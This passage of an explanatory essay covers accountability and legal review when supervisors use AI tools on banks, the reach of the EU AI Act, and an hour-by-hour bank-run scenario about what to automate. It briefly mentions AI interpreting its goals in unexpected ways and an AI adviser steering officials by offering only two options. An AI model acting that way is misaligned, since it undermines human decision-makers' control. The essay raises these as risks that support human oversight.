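An authority can retrain or dismiss a supervisor who makes a serious mistake, and prosecutors can sometimes bring charges. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that the authority has no equivalent way to hold AI responsible. An AI's mistake may also do more harm, since a single engine can repeat it at every bank.

In its consultation, the FSB suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped this idea from the final guidance and warned that AI reasons differently from people and may interpret its goals in unexpected ways, according to CFi.CN's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026), a Chinese news summary. The change makes sense for accountability, because calling software an employee could make it easier for managers to blame the software.

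An authority can divide responsibility according to what went wrong. An analyst answers for failing to check the loan files behind a finding, a manager for using a tool on a task nobody had tested it for, and the tool's owner for releasing a faulty update. The FSB suggests that firms write down who is responsible at each stage, and that people other than a tool's builders monitor it.

### What a bank can demand when it contests a finding

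Suppose the ECB supervises the property lender and orders it to hold more capital, because a tool indicated, and an analyst then concluded, that the lender had recognised too little loss on its loans. The lender disagrees. Its rights come mainly from Council Regulation 1024/2013, the EU law that gave the ECB its supervisory powers.

The ECB normally has to hear a bank before making a supervisory decision against it, and may rely only on objections that the bank has had a chance to comment on. In an emergency that threatens the financial system, it can make a provisional decision first and hear the bank afterwards. The ECB must also give reasons for its decision. In 2020 the EU's General Court annulled fines on Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries because the ECB had not adequately explained how it had set the amounts. A decision could be challenged on the same ground if the ECB's only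 explanation was that a model had produced a high risk score.

Danielsson and Uthemann also point out that a trained model's decisions are difficult for a court to review, because the model has no guidelines separate from the learned numbers that produce its decisions. When a court reviews a human supervisor's decision, it can ask what guidelines the authority gave and whether the supervisor followed them. If the lender's examiner counted every extended loan as a loss, the court can see whether the guidelines required this or the examiner misread them.

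The lender can also ask to see the ECB's file, but it has no right to see confidential information, which can include the ECB's internal documents and other banks' business secrets. If the tool judged the lender against its competitors, the lender may never see the comparison. The ECB can avoid this problem by basing the finding on evidence the lender can examine, such as 40 of the lender's own loan files in which developers had missed payments.

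An authority can test a draft decision by deleting the tool's output and asking whether the remaining facts still justify the decision. If they do not, the authority is not ready to decide. This test can fail because staff who already believe the tool may look only for facts that support it. The authority should therefore keep the version of the tool, the data it used, its output and the analyst's earlier view, so that a reviewer can reconstruct how the finding arose.

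The law already sets out who formally decides. The ECB's Supervisory Board drafts a decision, and the Governing Council adopts it unless the Council objects, though the ECB can delegate some decisions to senior managers. These decision-makers may know little about the AI tool, so the file should also name the analyst who checked the evidence, since that person can explain it to the lender and, if necessary, to a court.

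If the lender still disagrees, it has one month to ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review, a panel of independent experts, to review the decision. The panel's opinion does not bind the ECB. The lender can also challenge the decision in the EU courts, normally within two months. Neither step automatically suspends the decision, so the lender may have to raise the capital while it waits.

The courts check whether the ECB followed the procedure, got its facts right and avoided obvious errors of assessment, but they leave it room for judgement on complex questions. In 2023 the Court of Justice set aside a ruling in favour of Crédit Lyonnais because the lower court had replaced the ECB's assessment with its own. A court might therefore annul a decision that the ECB could not explain. But it is unlikely to investigate whether the tool raises too many false alarms across all banks, so the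 authority has to test that itself.

### Does the EU AI Act cover supervisors' tools?

The EU AI Act applies to public authorities that use AI, including EU institutions such as the ECB, but its requirements for human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes checking individuals' creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and certain kinds of law enforcement, but not the supervision of banks. An early-warning model or a tool that summarises banks' reports will therefore usually fall outside these requirements. The Act's right to an explanation will usually not apply either, because it covers decisions based on the high-risk systems in that list.

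Some supervisory tools come closer to the AI Act's high-risk categories. A market surveillance tool that profiles individual traders could count as law enforcement if the authority investigates crimes. The ECB's Heimdall helps staff judge whether a bank's proposed managers are suitable, which resembles evaluating job candidates, although the ECB is not the employer. For most findings about a bank's soundness, the ECB's duty to give reasons protects the bank more than the AI Act does.

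### A bank run, hour by hour

Giving reasons, holding hearings and deciding appeals takes weeks, but a bank run can be over in a day or two. Suppose the property lender has €20 billion in deposits and loses a quarter of them over ten hours, or €500 million an hour. A quarter is about the share of deposits that Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw on the first day of its run. The property lender has €2.5 billion in cash and can borrow another €1.5 billion from the central bank against assets it has already pledged.

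| Time | Money left | What people have to decide | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | €2.5 billion | Nothing yet | A tool that tracks withdrawals during the day |
| 09:00 | €2.0 billion | Is the alarm real? | The treasurer's direct number |
| 10:00 | €1.5 billion | Is the bank sound enough for an emergency loan? | A recent valuation of its assets |
| 12:00 | €2.0 billion, including the loan | Release the loan? | A named official with a lending limit, and a deputy |
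| 14:00 | €1.0 billion | Keep paying depositors or stop? | Legal powers and options that all the authorities know |
| 16:00 | Nothing | How to sell, support or close the bank? | Plans for each option |

An analyst has time to check the alarm. A large withdrawal may be one company paying for an acquisition, and the analyst can find out by phone. During a 15-minute call the bank loses €125 million, or 5% of its cash, which is an acceptable loss if the call avoids a serious mistake.

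Examiners have to value the bank's assets before the run, because they need weeks to review loans to struggling developers. Officials who start at 10:00 on the morning of the run will have to guess what the assets are worth. The central bank also has to agree beforehand which assets it will accept and test that the bank can transfer them. Silicon Valley Bank had not run test transactions with the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and it could not move its securities there quickly enough.

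The authority could also let a tool stop payments automatically once withdrawals pass a threshold. That would save time, but false alarms would do serious harm. If the tool checked each of the ECB's 114 banking groups on 250 working days a year and wrongly detected a run once in 10,000 checks, it would freeze payments at about three healthy groups a year. Any of those freezes could start a real run.

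The tool can safely do things that cause little harm if it is wrong. It can alert staff, collect the bank's latest figures, calculate how many hours of cash remain and call in the officials who must decide. Reversibility, which Morrison Foerster lists as a factor in the OCC's approach to banks' AI, is just as useful here. Breeden raises the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI caused a collapse. Authorities can lift a trading halt, but depositors who lose access to their money may not trust the bank again.

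People should make the choice at 14:00, because it may involve several authorities, public money and emergency law, and because AI has few similar cases to learn from. An AI adviser could also have the most influence at this point. If a tool gives tired officials only two options, a merger by evening or collapse, they need alternatives they prepared before the crisis. If the authorities stop payments at 16:00, they have until the next morning to compare the options. They can't count on the second day being calmer, since withdrawal requests at Silicon Valley Bank more than doubled on the second day of its run.

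When officials agree on rules beforehand, they still make the decision, but earlier. Those who set the lending limit and the alarm threshold answer for them, even if a tool applies them. They should review both after every rehearsal and whenever payment speeds or the bank's deposits change.
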